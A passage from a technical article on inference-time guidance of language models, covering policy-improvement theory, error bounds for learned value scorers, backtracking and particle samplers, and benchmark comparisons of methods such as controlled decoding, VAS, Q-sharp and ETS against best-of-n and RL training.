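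The tool's value then falls to its true average of 0.5. But exponential averages and plain averages do not combine into a single average over base completions, so evaluating the base policy once is no longer enough. The value of each message depends on how well the guided policy handles later messages. A conversation with N agent turns can therefore need N rounds of evaluation, starting from the last turn.

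For rewards of 0 or 1, the uncorrected exponential value does less harm because it still ranks options by the base policy's chance of success, so guidance by it can't lower the expected reward. However, it gives the same score to an option whose success depends on a tool's coin flip and one whose success depends on a later choice that the base policy gets right half the time, although guidance can improve the odds only for the second.

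Agents may also lose the ability to restart from any prefix. An agent can't send ten alternative messages to the same customer and see how each conversation ends, or cancel a payment after every simulation. It needs a model of the user or website, including facts that the transcript does not show. To reduce the extra simulation, Bertsekas suggests averaging over the random replies to the candidate action, then assuming a typical reply at each later step of the lookahead. The first replies need the full average because the Newton step depends on them.

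### Inference cost

The table below compares the work needed to write one token. Each base-model call generates one token. Each scorer call evaluates one text, except in GenARM, where it scores the whole vocabulary.

| Method | Base-model calls | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 0 |
| Full simulation: 20 candidates, 16 completions each, 500-token response | about 80,000 | 320 |
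| Truncated rollout: 10 candidates, 20 simulated tokens each | about 200 | 10 |
| Learned scorer on 10 candidates | 1 | 10 |
| GenARM | 1 | 1 |
| Best of 8 blocks of 16 tokens | 8 | 0.5 |
| Best-of-8 on whole responses of 256 tokens | 8 | 0.03 |
| Learned scorer on 10 candidates, at 20% of positions | 1 | 2 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to running time. Xu and colleagues timed the generation of 128 tokens with 7-billion-parameter models. GenARM took 7.28 seconds and ARGS, which scores each candidate separately, took 7.74. The difference is probably small because the candidates are scored in parallel. Transfer Q* took 130.53 seconds.

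#### Guidance at a few positions

The last row of the table describes the sparse steering method of Hu and colleagues, which applies guidance only where the base policy's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning several tokens are plausible. Elsewhere, it samples from the base policy unchanged.

Sparse steering keeps the guarantee if the base values are exact, because the advantage is zero wherever the sampler does nothing. Under weak guidance, skipping a position where the base policy is nearly certain also loses little. The gain from weak guidance is λ times the variance of the base value across next tokens, which is at most about 0.01 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Stronger guidance could still select a valuable rare token there, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later.

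In nearly all their tests, performance peaked when 20% to 80% of tokens were guided, and guiding more gave no further gain or made the responses worse. They attribute this partly to noise in the learned values. GPT-4o graded Qwen3-4B's responses to general instructions out of 10, and the averages were 7.17 without guidance, 7.18 with guidance at every token and 7.69 with sparse guidance. On harmful requests, guidance at every token scored slightly higher than sparse guidance, at 9.56 against 9.34.

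Using entropy to choose which positions to guide worked better than choosing them at random, by their place in the response or by attention patterns. For safety, guiding only the first tokens worked about as well when the sampler guided few positions, because most of the uncertain points in responses to harmful requests come early. In responses to general instructions, the uncertain points are spread more evenly.

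Hu and colleagues report that guidance at about 20% of positions matches best-of-8 in most settings. They put its overhead at about twice the compute of ordinary decoding, and the saving over best-of-8 at about four times. If that overhead excludes the base model's own call, the total is three calls per token against eight, and the saving is closer to 2.7 times. When they combined sparse guidance with best-of-n, sampling ran 5.5 to 18.9 times faster than best-of-n alone at matched quality, but needed about twice as much memory to hold the second model.

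| Condition | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transitions | Met for single responses, but not with users or tools | Uncorrected exponential values reward luck; the base-value step still improves the average |
| Fully observed state | Met for single responses; agents may face hidden facts | Simulations must draw the hidden facts at random |
| Finite length | Met | Backward induction applies |
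| Restart from any prefix | Met for text, but often not for live users and websites | Base values require a model of the environment |
| Base policy's choices remain available | Met by random draws, but not always by top-k lists | Top-k can lose up to the omitted probability per token |
| Prefix score equals the base value | Controlled decoding aims at it; ARGS and GenARM do not | Other scores have no guarantee of improvement |
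| Terminal value is close to the base value | Not met by reward models for complete responses | Truncated rollout can lose up to 2ε per token |
| Affordable evaluation | Not met by full simulation | Systems use learned scorers, blocks or sparse guidance |

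## What happens when the value function is learned and partly wrong?

The improvement theorem assumes exact base values, but a trained scorer predicts them with some error. We assume its predictions V̂ are within ε of the true base value V at every prefix.

### A bound that grows with length

Let ẑ be the token with the highest predicted value. Then

V(s, ẑ) ≥ V̂(s, ẑ) − ε ≥ Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V̂(s, z) − ε ≥ V(s) − 2ε

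The middle step holds because the highest prediction is at least the average, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. The greedy policy's advantage is therefore at least −2ε at every prefix. By the performance difference lemma, the greedy policy loses at most 2εH in expected reward relative to the base policy over a response with H decisions. The same bound holds for sampled guidance at any λ, because favouring high predictions when sampling also raises the average prediction.

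With 500 tokens, the bound allows a loss of up to 1,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.001. Simulation could hardly deliver that accuracy, because when the true chance of success is one half, a standard error of 0.001 requires 250,000 completions per prefix.

A scorer can come close to this worst case even if all its errors are small. Suppose a stock phrase lowers the reward by slightly less than 2ε each time it appears. If the scorer overrates the phrase by ε and underrates every alternative by ε, the greedy policy uses the phrase at every opportunity.

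Choosing among blocks of tokens instead of single tokens reduces H, the number of choices per response. With 50-token blocks, H falls to 10, and the guarantee becomes informative once the value error ε is below 0.05. With a single choice among whole responses, the only remaining error is in scoring finished responses. Longer blocks do not make the scorer more accurate, though.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound of the same size for learned exponential values. If the learned values are within ε of the true ones, guided decoding comes within 2εH of the highest achievable reward minus KL penalty. They also construct a case in which this gap grows in proportion to H.

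### Which errors accumulate

Two of their examples show how harmless-looking errors add up. In the first, the base policy writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response succeeds if it contains no c. Among successful responses, a and b should be equally common. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a relative error of ε.

With ε = 0.1, guided decoding writes the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A 500-letter response then contains 262 a's on average instead of 250, a shift of about one standard deviation. The total variation distance between the guided and correct distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is about 0.4 at 500 letters and 0.7 at 2,000. For a response of H letters, it grows in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1. Every guided response still succeeds,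 so the error reduces variety and increases drift from the base model without lowering reward.

The second example does lose reward. The base policy writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and η = 1/H. The KL-penalised optimum writes 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose the scorer lags by one token, giving each prefix the correct value of the prefix one token shorter. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, which cancels in normalization, so guided decoding reproduces the base policy exactly. For 500 tokens, the whole improvement disappears even though each exponential value is off by at most 0.0013. The example depends on strong guidance, because η = 1/H means λ = 500.

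Training can produce a value function that detects mistakes late. In a synthetic test by Rohatgi and colleagues, the last letter of each block showed whether the sum of the letters before it was odd or even, and an odd sum meant failure. The networks learned to read that last letter well before they learned to compute the sum one position earlier, so for much of training their scores registered a mistake one letter too late.

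Errors do not accumulate when the scorer is consistent, meaning that its prediction at every unfinished prefix equals the average of its predictions one token later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. Its predictions are then the exact base values of another reward r̂, defined as the score it gives each finished response. One step cannot lower the expected value of r̂. If r̂ is within ε of the true reward on every finished response, the expected true reward can fall by at most 2ε, however long the response is.

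Rohatgi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for exponential values. A designer can guarantee consistency by defining the values through the ratio between a second language model's probabilities and the base model's, whereas training a network to predict each prefix's value by regression doesn't guarantee it. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why such implicit values guided the choice of single tokens better than directly trained ones in earlier experiments.

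The Bellman error measures the inconsistency at a prefix:

b(s) = V̂(s) − Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V̂(s, z)

Its size is at most 2ε. It also determines what remains of the limit on the density ratio. With exact values, the intermediate terms cancel and leave only the difference between the final reward and the prompt's value. With learned values, each token leaves a residual:

π_λ(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(λ · [r(y) − V̂(s_0) + Σ_t b(s_t)])

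The limit on how much more likely guidance can make a bad response assumes that the scorer gives finished responses their actual reward. Bellman errors of opposite sign cancel, but systematic ones add up. At λ = 2, an error of 0.01 at each of 500 tokens loosens the limit by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The theory then no longer rules out a bad response becoming much more likely than it was under the base policy.

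Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, identify the Bellman error as what determines how much computation a sampler needs to correct a learned scorer. If the exponentiated values have a relative Bellman error of order 1/H, where H is the number of decisions in a response, the sampler can reach the KL-penalised optimum to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in H. Even compounded over H decisions, errors of this size keep every prediction within a constant factor of the true value. With larger errors, the time can grow exponentially. They also prove that guiding a single response from left to right, without any correction, cannot reach the optimum to arbitrary accuracy unless the scorer is perfect.

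### Correcting errors by backtracking

The lagging scorer can't help choose the next token, but its score shows whether the previous token was good, which is useful to a sampler that can delete tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues propose such a sampler, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). It generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for approximate counting.

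Let w(s) be the base policy's average of exp(r/η) from prefix s, which is the exponential value before taking the logarithm, and let ŵ(s) be its learned estimate. (For a correctness check, w can simply be the chance of success.) VGB works as follows:

1. Start from the bare prompt.
2. At a prefix s, give each possible next token z the weight π_ref(z | s) · ŵ(s, z), as in ordinary guided decoding.
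3. Give the deletion of the last token the weight ŵ(s).
4. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight, and repeat for a fixed number of moves.
5. If the walk ends at an unfinished prefix, start again.

In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the walk also stays where it is half the time.

If the scorer is consistent, the weights of the next tokens add up to ŵ(s), so the walk goes back half the time. If ŵ(s) is 0.8 but those weights add up to only 0.2, the walk goes back with probability 0.8. The walk therefore tends to remove the last token of a prefix that scores well but whose continuations score badly.

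The walk reaches the right distribution because each move has the same weight as its reverse, once every weight at a prefix s is multiplied by π_ref(s), the probability that the base policy writes s. Adding a token z to s then has weight π_ref(s, z) · ŵ(s, z), and so does deleting it. In the long run, a walk with this symmetry visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its moves. A finished response y has only one move, the deletion of its last token, which has weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/η) if the sampler knows the true reward. The walk therefore visits finished responses in the same proportions as the KL-penalised optimum. Value errors at unfinished prefixes affect how long the walk takes but not these proportions.

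#### Guarantee and cost

Suppose that every ŵ is within a factor κ of its true value and that finished responses get their true reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk comes close to the optimum after H² · κ⁴ moves, ignoring constants and logarithms. The walk may end at an unfinished prefix, and restarting it until it finishes can raise the total to order H³. A modified walk that stays longer at finished responses reduces the total to order H².

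For 500 single-token decisions, H² is 250,000, while ordinary guided decoding takes 500 moves. For 10 blocks, H² is 100, but each move then requires sampling candidate blocks. VGB thus stops errors from accumulating with length but needs more computation. If the true reward is unknown, VGB cannot converge to the optimum.

A second theorem requires the relative errors to be small only on average over prefixes sampled from the optimum, but its guarantee is weaker. After a number of moves that grows with H⁵, VGB gives most of the optimum's typical responses at least a fraction of order 1/H of their probability under the optimum. Taking on the order of H such samples and keeping the best recovers nearly the optimum's expected reward.

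#### Tests on brackets and code

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced strings of round and square brackets (the Dyck grammar). In the training data, 80% of the brackets were square. The base policy did badly on a prompt of 16 round brackets, so they trained a scorer on 10,000 of the base policy's completions and drew 3,000 completions with each sampling method. The samplers had no access to the true reward in this test.

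| Method | Steps per response | Accuracy | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Ordinary guided decoding | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Guided decoding without backtracking produced most of the gain over the base policy, despite the imperfect scorer. VGB then removed most of the remaining failures and kept the variety. But choosing nearly greedily among eight candidates was more accurate than VGB and took about a third as many steps, so backtracking was not necessary for high reward in this test. Momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by a factor of five. In a separate test on 12 prompts, however, it eliminated VGB's advantage in matching the correct distribution.

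Backtracking helps because ordinary guided decoding made many of its mistakes between the fourth and eighth of the 17 positions, and the scorer's average predicted value dropped soon afterwards.

The code test used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB and ordinary guided decoding both checked the true reward at the end, so they returned only valid responses, and the test compared only how those responses were distributed. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for guided decoding, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of distinct test cases.

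In a further comparison on the same task, VGB was more accurate when the scorer used an average of the model's internal states over the response so far. This advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the state at the latest token.

These experiments also depart from the theorem because the program stops at the first finished response instead of running for a fixed number of moves. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the output.

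#### Later samplers

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a parallel alternative called sequential Monte Carlo. The program extends N unfinished responses, called particles, by one token each, then resamples them according to their predicted values, so that promising prefixes multiply and poor ones disappear. The running time grows with H if the particles run in parallel, whereas VGB needs at least on the order of H² sequential moves. But the number of particles must also grow with H. The proven error is of order H/√N, and the method needs at least about √H particles even with a perfect scorer.

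Golowich and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of particles is enough for all sequence lengths if a method decides which particles to keep without using scores from later positions. This holds even if every score is within a constant factor of the true value.

On the Math500 benchmark, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 for the vast majority of problems. However, accuracy did not follow the theory's measure of scorer error. When Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the scorer separated good prefixes from bad ones on 10 problems, settings that took the guided distribution further from the correct one often gave more right answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also some correct ones. A scorer can therefore help find a correct answer even if it is poor for sampling from the KL-penalised optimum.

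When the aim is only to reach one correct answer, the best procedure needs little backtracking. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) prove in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* that it keeps the prefix with the fewest expected steps left to a solution and extends it repeatedly until an extension has fewer. If each query of this expected number has fresh random noise, a modified version remains efficient by averaging out the noise. If an adversary can choose errors of a few percent, no efficient algorithm exists. A trained network usually makes the same error each time it reads the same prefix, so averaging repeated queries does not help.

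Two more papers extend VGB beyond left-to-right text. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies it to continuous data. In a test with known correct samples, the continuous-data method reached similar accuracy at every level of scorer error but needed more steps when the error was larger.

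### Training on the wrong prefixes

The bounds so far assume a limit on the error at every prefix, but training controls only the average error over the training data. Controlled decoding normally trains its scorer on responses from the base policy. The guided policy then produces some prefixes that the base policy rarely generates.

Suppose one kind of opening occurs in 1 of 1,000 base responses and leads to success half the time. A training set of 10,000 responses contains about 10 examples, so the estimate of its success rate has a standard error of 0.16. If the estimate is too high, strong guidance may produce this opening in a third of all responses, and the sampler then relies most on an estimate based on very little data.

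The density ratio limits this effect. If guidance makes no prefix more than C times as likely as before, the average error over guided prefixes is at most C times the average over base prefixes. With exact values and a prompt value of 0.36, C is at most 3.6 at λ = 2 but can reach 600 at λ = 10. Bellman errors loosen the limit further.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a scorer can be very accurate on average and still fail badly. In their example, the base policy writes random bits. The optimal policy writes zeros for the first half of the response, then follows one particular sequence at least half the time. The scorer is correct in the first half but contains no information about that sequence. Its average relative error over the base policy's prefixes is exponentially small because the base policy almost never writes the run of zeros. Yet no sampler that relies on this scorer can reliably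 find the sequence.

#### Data aggregation

The usual remedy comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. A small mistake can lead the program into situations that the expert's demonstrations never covered. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets the program act and asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the program reached. It then retrains the program on these answers and all earlier data.

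Zhou and colleagues use a similar loop to train the scorer for Q♯. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a random position in the response.
2. Let the current guided policy write up to that position, and let the base policy finish.
3. Record the final reward for every prefix from the switch onwards.
4. Add these examples to the data from all earlier rounds and retrain the scorer.

Prefixes before the switch get no label because the guided policy wrote part of what followed them. In the example above, suppose guidance writes the openings of a second set of 10,000 responses and every switch comes after the opening. About 3,300 of those responses would be of the rare kind, and the standard error would fall from 0.16 to 0.009.

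This loop repeats only the data collection, so it differs from policy iteration even though each round starts from an improved policy. The target stays fixed, so old examples remain valid, whereas policy iteration needs fresh ones for each new policy. The loop works equally well for plain base values, and the result is then still one policy improvement step, with a more accurate scorer.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the KL-penalised optimum, averaged over K rounds, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, and nearly as fast as 1/K when the base policy's rewards vary little. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward distribution. The bound is proportional to the number of possible actions, which is the vocabulary size when each action is a single token, so it is little help in estimating how many rounds a real system needs.

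### Taking only part of the step

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration deals with the same mismatch by keeping the new policy close to the old one. Instead of switching to an improved policy π′, it uses a mixture:

π_α(z | s) = (1 − α) · π_ref(z | s) + α · π′(z | s)

At each decision, the program follows π′ with probability α and the base policy otherwise. Let A be the sum of the advantages of π′ along a response, averaged over responses that the base policy writes, and let m be the largest size of its advantage at any prefix. After t decisions, the mixture has followed only the base policy with probability at least 1 − αt, so for small α it mostly visits the base policy's own prefixes. Adapting their argument to H decisions gives

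gain ≥ αA − α² · m · H²

If A is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement. The scorer does not have to be accurate everywhere, because A depends only on the prefixes that the base policy writes. A developer can measure A without trusting the scorer by cutting base responses at random positions, letting π′ make one decision, and having the base policy finish. The average change in reward, multiplied by H, estimates A.

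The guaranteed gain is small. With 10 blocks, A = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the best α is 0.0125, which guarantees a gain of 0.003. Larger improvements take many rounds, and each round requires evaluating the latest mixture.

A limit on λ also keeps the new policy close to the old one, by changing every token's probability slightly instead of changing a few decisions completely. Under weak guidance with learned values,

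gain ≈ λ · E_ref Σ_t Cov_z(V, V̂)

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's next tokens at s_t. This sum plays the same part as A. If the predictions and the true values tend to rise together on the base policy's prefixes, a small enough λ improves the reward, however inaccurate the scorer is elsewhere.

For larger λ, sampling still gives a better guarantee than the greedy step. Let d be the total variation distance between the guided and base distributions of the next token. The two KL divergences between these distributions add up to at least 4d², so the predicted advantage is at least 4d²/λ. Errors of at most ε can overstate the advantage by no more than 2εd. The true advantage is therefore at least

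4d²/λ − 2εd ≥ −λε²/4

and the total loss relative to the base policy is at most λε²H/4. At λ = 2 and 500 tokens, this guarantee means something for errors up to 0.063, whereas the greedy bound is already empty at 0.001. The errors must stay this small on the prefixes that the guided policy writes, which is what data aggregation is for.

Lowering λ reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss. If the covariance is negative on the base policy's prefixes, guidance at any small λ lowers the reward, and only a better scorer can help.

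## How much does one step gain in experiments?

The bounds for learned scorers are too loose to predict how much a step gains in practice. Measured gains range from almost nothing to more than a trained policy achieves, and they depend heavily on how many decisions each response involves and how accurately the scorer predicts the value of those decisions.

### Length, helpfulness and summaries

Mudgal and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024 on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model that served as both base model and scorer. They compared controlled decoding with best-of-n and with three ways of retraining the model: PPO, which is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO and IPO, which train on pairs of better and worse responses.

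The first reward was the length of the response, which a program can calculate exactly. Guidance at every token gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than all three training methods. Blockwise guidance did better still, and with K = 6 candidates per block it matched best-of-50 in both length and divergence.

That result involves very few decisions. Mudgal and colleagues report an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, and multiply it by the number of blocks for blockwise guidance. The bound is 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats for one choice among six candidate blocks. Equal divergence therefore implies about three blocks per response, so scorer errors had little chance to accumulate.

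The second reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared the guided responses with the base model's. Token-level guidance improved only slightly on the baselines. Blockwise guidance improved on them much more but did not match best-of-n. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise guidance beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n.

Inaccurate scorers probably explain part of the shortfall. On complete responses from the helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with the human preference 71% of the time, while the scorers agreed 63% of the time. The value of a finished response should equal its reward, so the scorers were inaccurate even when they had no future text to predict. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the scorers' lower accuracy to noisy training data. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses the reward model directly.

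Larger blocks gave higher win rates at the same divergence, up to 32 tokens, the longest length tested. In theory, this could be because larger blocks mean fewer decisions, so base values leave out less of what later guidance can achieve, and scorer errors accumulate less. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

Some of the gain in helpfulness may also come from longer answers. Guidance towards helpfulness made responses longer, and the win rate fell when Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to restore the original length.

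#### Better results from token-level guidance

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, obtained much larger gains by guiding every token. Their method, VAS, uses the same base-value rule, so it is one policy improvement step, with the shortfall described earlier. They present it as the solution to the KL-constrained problem over whole responses, but their proof optimises each token as if it had no effect on later prefixes.

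VAS scores only the most probable tokens (20 in the summary experiments) and gives every other token the average value of the scored ones. Rare tokens therefore remain possible, and guidance does not change their total probability much. Results became considerably worse when Han and colleagues removed this correction.

One test of VAS used LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, with three rewards for summaries: faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. GPT-4 compared the summaries in pairs. The table averages its preferences over the three rewards.

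| Opponent | Share of comparisons won by VAS |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 75.0% |
| PPO | 60.1% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% |

VAS roughly equalled best-of-128 with at most a sixth of the computation. On conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward than VAS, but GPT-4 chose the VAS summaries over PPO's 56% of the time.

In a second test, on conversations, VAS beat DPO 55% of the time and was again comparable to best-of-128. PPO did poorly, although Han and colleagues tried three implementations and more than 20 settings. They describe its training as unstable on this dataset, so its result is weak evidence of what a well-trained policy could achieve.

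Scorer accuracy may explain some of the difference from controlled decoding. Han and colleagues trained scorers on 32,000, 64,000 and 96,000 examples and measured each scorer's error against the average reward of ten completions from half-written responses. As the training set grew, the mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.811 to 0.676, and the reward of the guided text rose from 0.287 to 0.355 to 0.411. The two projects also used different base models, rewards and judges, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the scorers.

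Newer evidence still favours choosing among whole responses when safety is a constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, combines a helpfulness reward with a limit on harmful output. Best-of-n performed best of the token-level and sequence-level methods the paper compares, and came close to models fine-tuned directly on preferences.

### Mathematics with a learned scorer

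Zhou and colleagues compared guidance by base values and by exponential values on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The base models were the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The scorer had 1 billion parameters. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved with one sampled answer.

| Base model and test | Base accuracy | With base values | With exponential values | KL, base values | KL, exponential values |
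|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The clearest gain is for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where base values add 8.7 points and exponential values add 9.3. The other differences in accuracy are small compared with sampling noise, since with one answer per problem, the standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points on MATH and 1 point on GSM8K. Exponential values still gave higher accuracy in all four comparisons, and at a much lower divergence.

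#### What the divergence reveals

Zhou and colleagues give η = 0.1 for their own method, Q♯, but no η for the base-value results. With exact values of either kind, the average divergence over whole responses is at most the average gain divided by η. At η = 0.1, that limit is never more than 10 nats, and for the observed gain of 1.4 points it is 0.14 nats. But the reported divergence for Llama 3.1 on MATH is 26.8.

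A smaller η would raise the limit, but a step with exact values still could not produce these results. A divergence of 26.8 nats with a gain of 0.014 would require λ to be at least 1,900. With λ that large and exact values, the improved policy would solve almost every problem that the base model solves even 1% of the time, so the gain would be far larger than 0.014.

The sampling settings complicate this comparison. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8, which favours likely tokens, and used nucleus sampling, which removed the least likely tokens, with a combined probability of up to 10%. If they measured divergence from the unmodified distribution, these settings alone would increase it. Nucleus sampling could add up to 0.11 nats per generated token, and the lower temperature would add more. This may be why Q♯ also exceeds its limit, diverging by 8.69 nats when exact values would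 allow 0.28.

But both methods used the same settings, so the settings probably don't explain the 18-nat difference between the methods. Errors in the learned values are a more likely cause, and stronger guidance may have amplified them. This explanation is also supported by Zhou and colleagues' results on GSM8K validation problems, where accuracy eventually fell below the base model's as they strengthened base-value guidance. The improvement theorem rules out such a drop when the base values are exact.

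The gains are also small compared with what the theory predicts. With exact base values and λ = 10, one step would raise the base model's chance of solving a problem from 20% to at least 89%. If even a modest fraction of problems were like this, the gain could exceed the 2.8 points that Q♯ achieved on MATH with Llama 3.1.

The same scorer was much more useful for choosing among finished answers. Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers from the base model and kept the one with the highest score, then did the same with eight guided answers.

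| Method | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3.1, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One base answer | 69.1 | 43.9 |
| One guided answer (Q♯) | 78.4 | 46.7 |
| Best of eight base answers | 85.9 | 54.0 |
| Best of eight guided answers | 86.0 | 54.0 |

Choosing among eight answers takes more computation than guiding the generation of one, but it raised accuracy by 16.8 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH. Guiding the eight answers as well added almost nothing. Guidance did help when the system took a majority vote over eight answers instead, raising accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1% on GSM8K and from 57.0% to 60.1% on MATH.

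#### A second round of data

Zhou and colleagues also retrained the Q♯ scorer with added responses that the guided policy began and the base policy finished. This raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH. Further rounds of retraining brought no major improvement.

Each validation set had about 750 problems, so gains of about one point are within the noise. Training on every prefix after the switch to the base policy, instead of only the first, made a larger difference, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH.

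These experiments give the scorer correct labels, which most alignment tasks lack. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a guidance model on preferences between responses. This model performed comparably to Q♯ with a known reward and better than Q♯ with a reward model learned from preferences. Part of the gain in mathematics may therefore disappear when developers first have to learn the reward.

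### Repairing a shortcut

In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, guidance succeeded where training failed. The task uses a star graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The model reads the list of edges and must write the path from the centre to a given goal. GPT-2 models trained on correct paths learn the shortcut of picking a first node at random and following its path to the end, so with d paths they succeed 1/d of the time.

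Zhou and colleagues then trained on another 200,000 graphs with several methods. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and RPO, a variant of DPO, never rose above an accuracy of 1/d. DPO fell to zero on two of the three graph types because it lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect paths. Guidance by base values and guidance by exponential values both came close to perfect accuracy.

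This task suits a single improvement step unusually well because only the choice of the first node matters. After that, the base model follows the path. The correct first node has a base value near 1, and the others have values near 0. The scorer only has to recognise the right path, while training has to change a habit stored in the model's weights, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is hard to unlearn. The result is weak evidence of what one step would gain on long answers that require many dependent choices.

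### Guiding a different or larger model

A scorer trained on one base model often works on another, although the theory doesn't guarantee this because the scorer's base values describe a different policy. Such transfer is useful because guidance would be much less convenient if every base model needed a new scorer. Mudgal and colleagues trained their scorers for PaLM 2-XXS and used them without retraining on PaLM 2-S for length and on PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness. In both cases, blockwise guidance performed about as well as best-of-n.

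The scorer also worked on a model already trained with DPO. At a total divergence of about 5 nats, roughly half of it from DPO, the guided DPO model needed 8 candidates per block to match the original model guided with 32, because training had already supplied part of the improvement. But with four candidates each, blockwise guidance and best-of-n improved the DPO model's helpfulness about equally.

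A scorer can be much smaller than the model it guides. Han and colleagues used a scorer with 1 billion parameters to guide Llama-2 7B in conversations, and GPT-4 rated the guided responses above the base model's in 68% of comparisons. A scorer of the same size improved GPT-3.5's use of a home-search tool, even though only the five most probable tokens were available at each step. The success rate rose from 17.4% to 27.9% without an example in the prompt, and from 62.8% to 84.5% with one.

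The gains were smaller when Zhou and colleagues guided 70-billion-parameter models on MATH with exponential values. A 1-billion-parameter scorer raised Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%. Scorers of the same sizes raised Llama 3 from 45.6% to 46.4% and 46.7%. With 500 problems, only the largest of these gains, 3.5 points, is close to distinguishable from noise.

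### Simulated completions on newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, avoid learned scorers by simulating completions while the model writes. They tested Qwen3 models with the extended reasoning mode off and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The program works as follows:

1. Divide the answer into four or eight blocks.
2. For each block, sample between 5 and 20 candidates from the base model.
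3. Complete each candidate several times, usually three.
4. Average exp(r/η) over the completions, with η = 0.1, and choose a block with probability proportional to this average.

ETS therefore guides with exponential values. Without access to the correct answer, the program gives a reward of 1 to completions that agree with the majority of sampled answers and 0 to the rest. A completion with reward 1 counts e^10, or about 22,000, times as much as one with reward 0, so a block's weight is almost proportional to its number of successful completions.

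Li and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards each response relative to others for the same prompt. They trained the GRPO model for 205 steps on MATH. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Test | Base | Best-of-n | ETS | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.0 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.4 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
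| Science questions (GPQA) | 34.3 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 65.9 |
| Average | 60.6 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

On MATH, best-of-50 with the same majority reward gained 5.2 points and ETS gained 12.4. Choosing blocks during generation therefore seems to improve accuracy more than only choosing among finished answers. Using more blocks also improved accuracy on HumanEval. But ETS generated up to 115 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH, compared with 50 times for best-of-50. Parallel processing kept ETS's average running time across the four tests to 7.35 times that of the base model.

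The comparison with GRPO favours ETS in other ways too. The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics, so its programming and science results measure transfer. It also generated a single answer, while ETS benefited from a vote over many samples. A fairer test would take a vote over the GRPO model's samples as well, using a similar amount of computation.

### The share of the gain from full training

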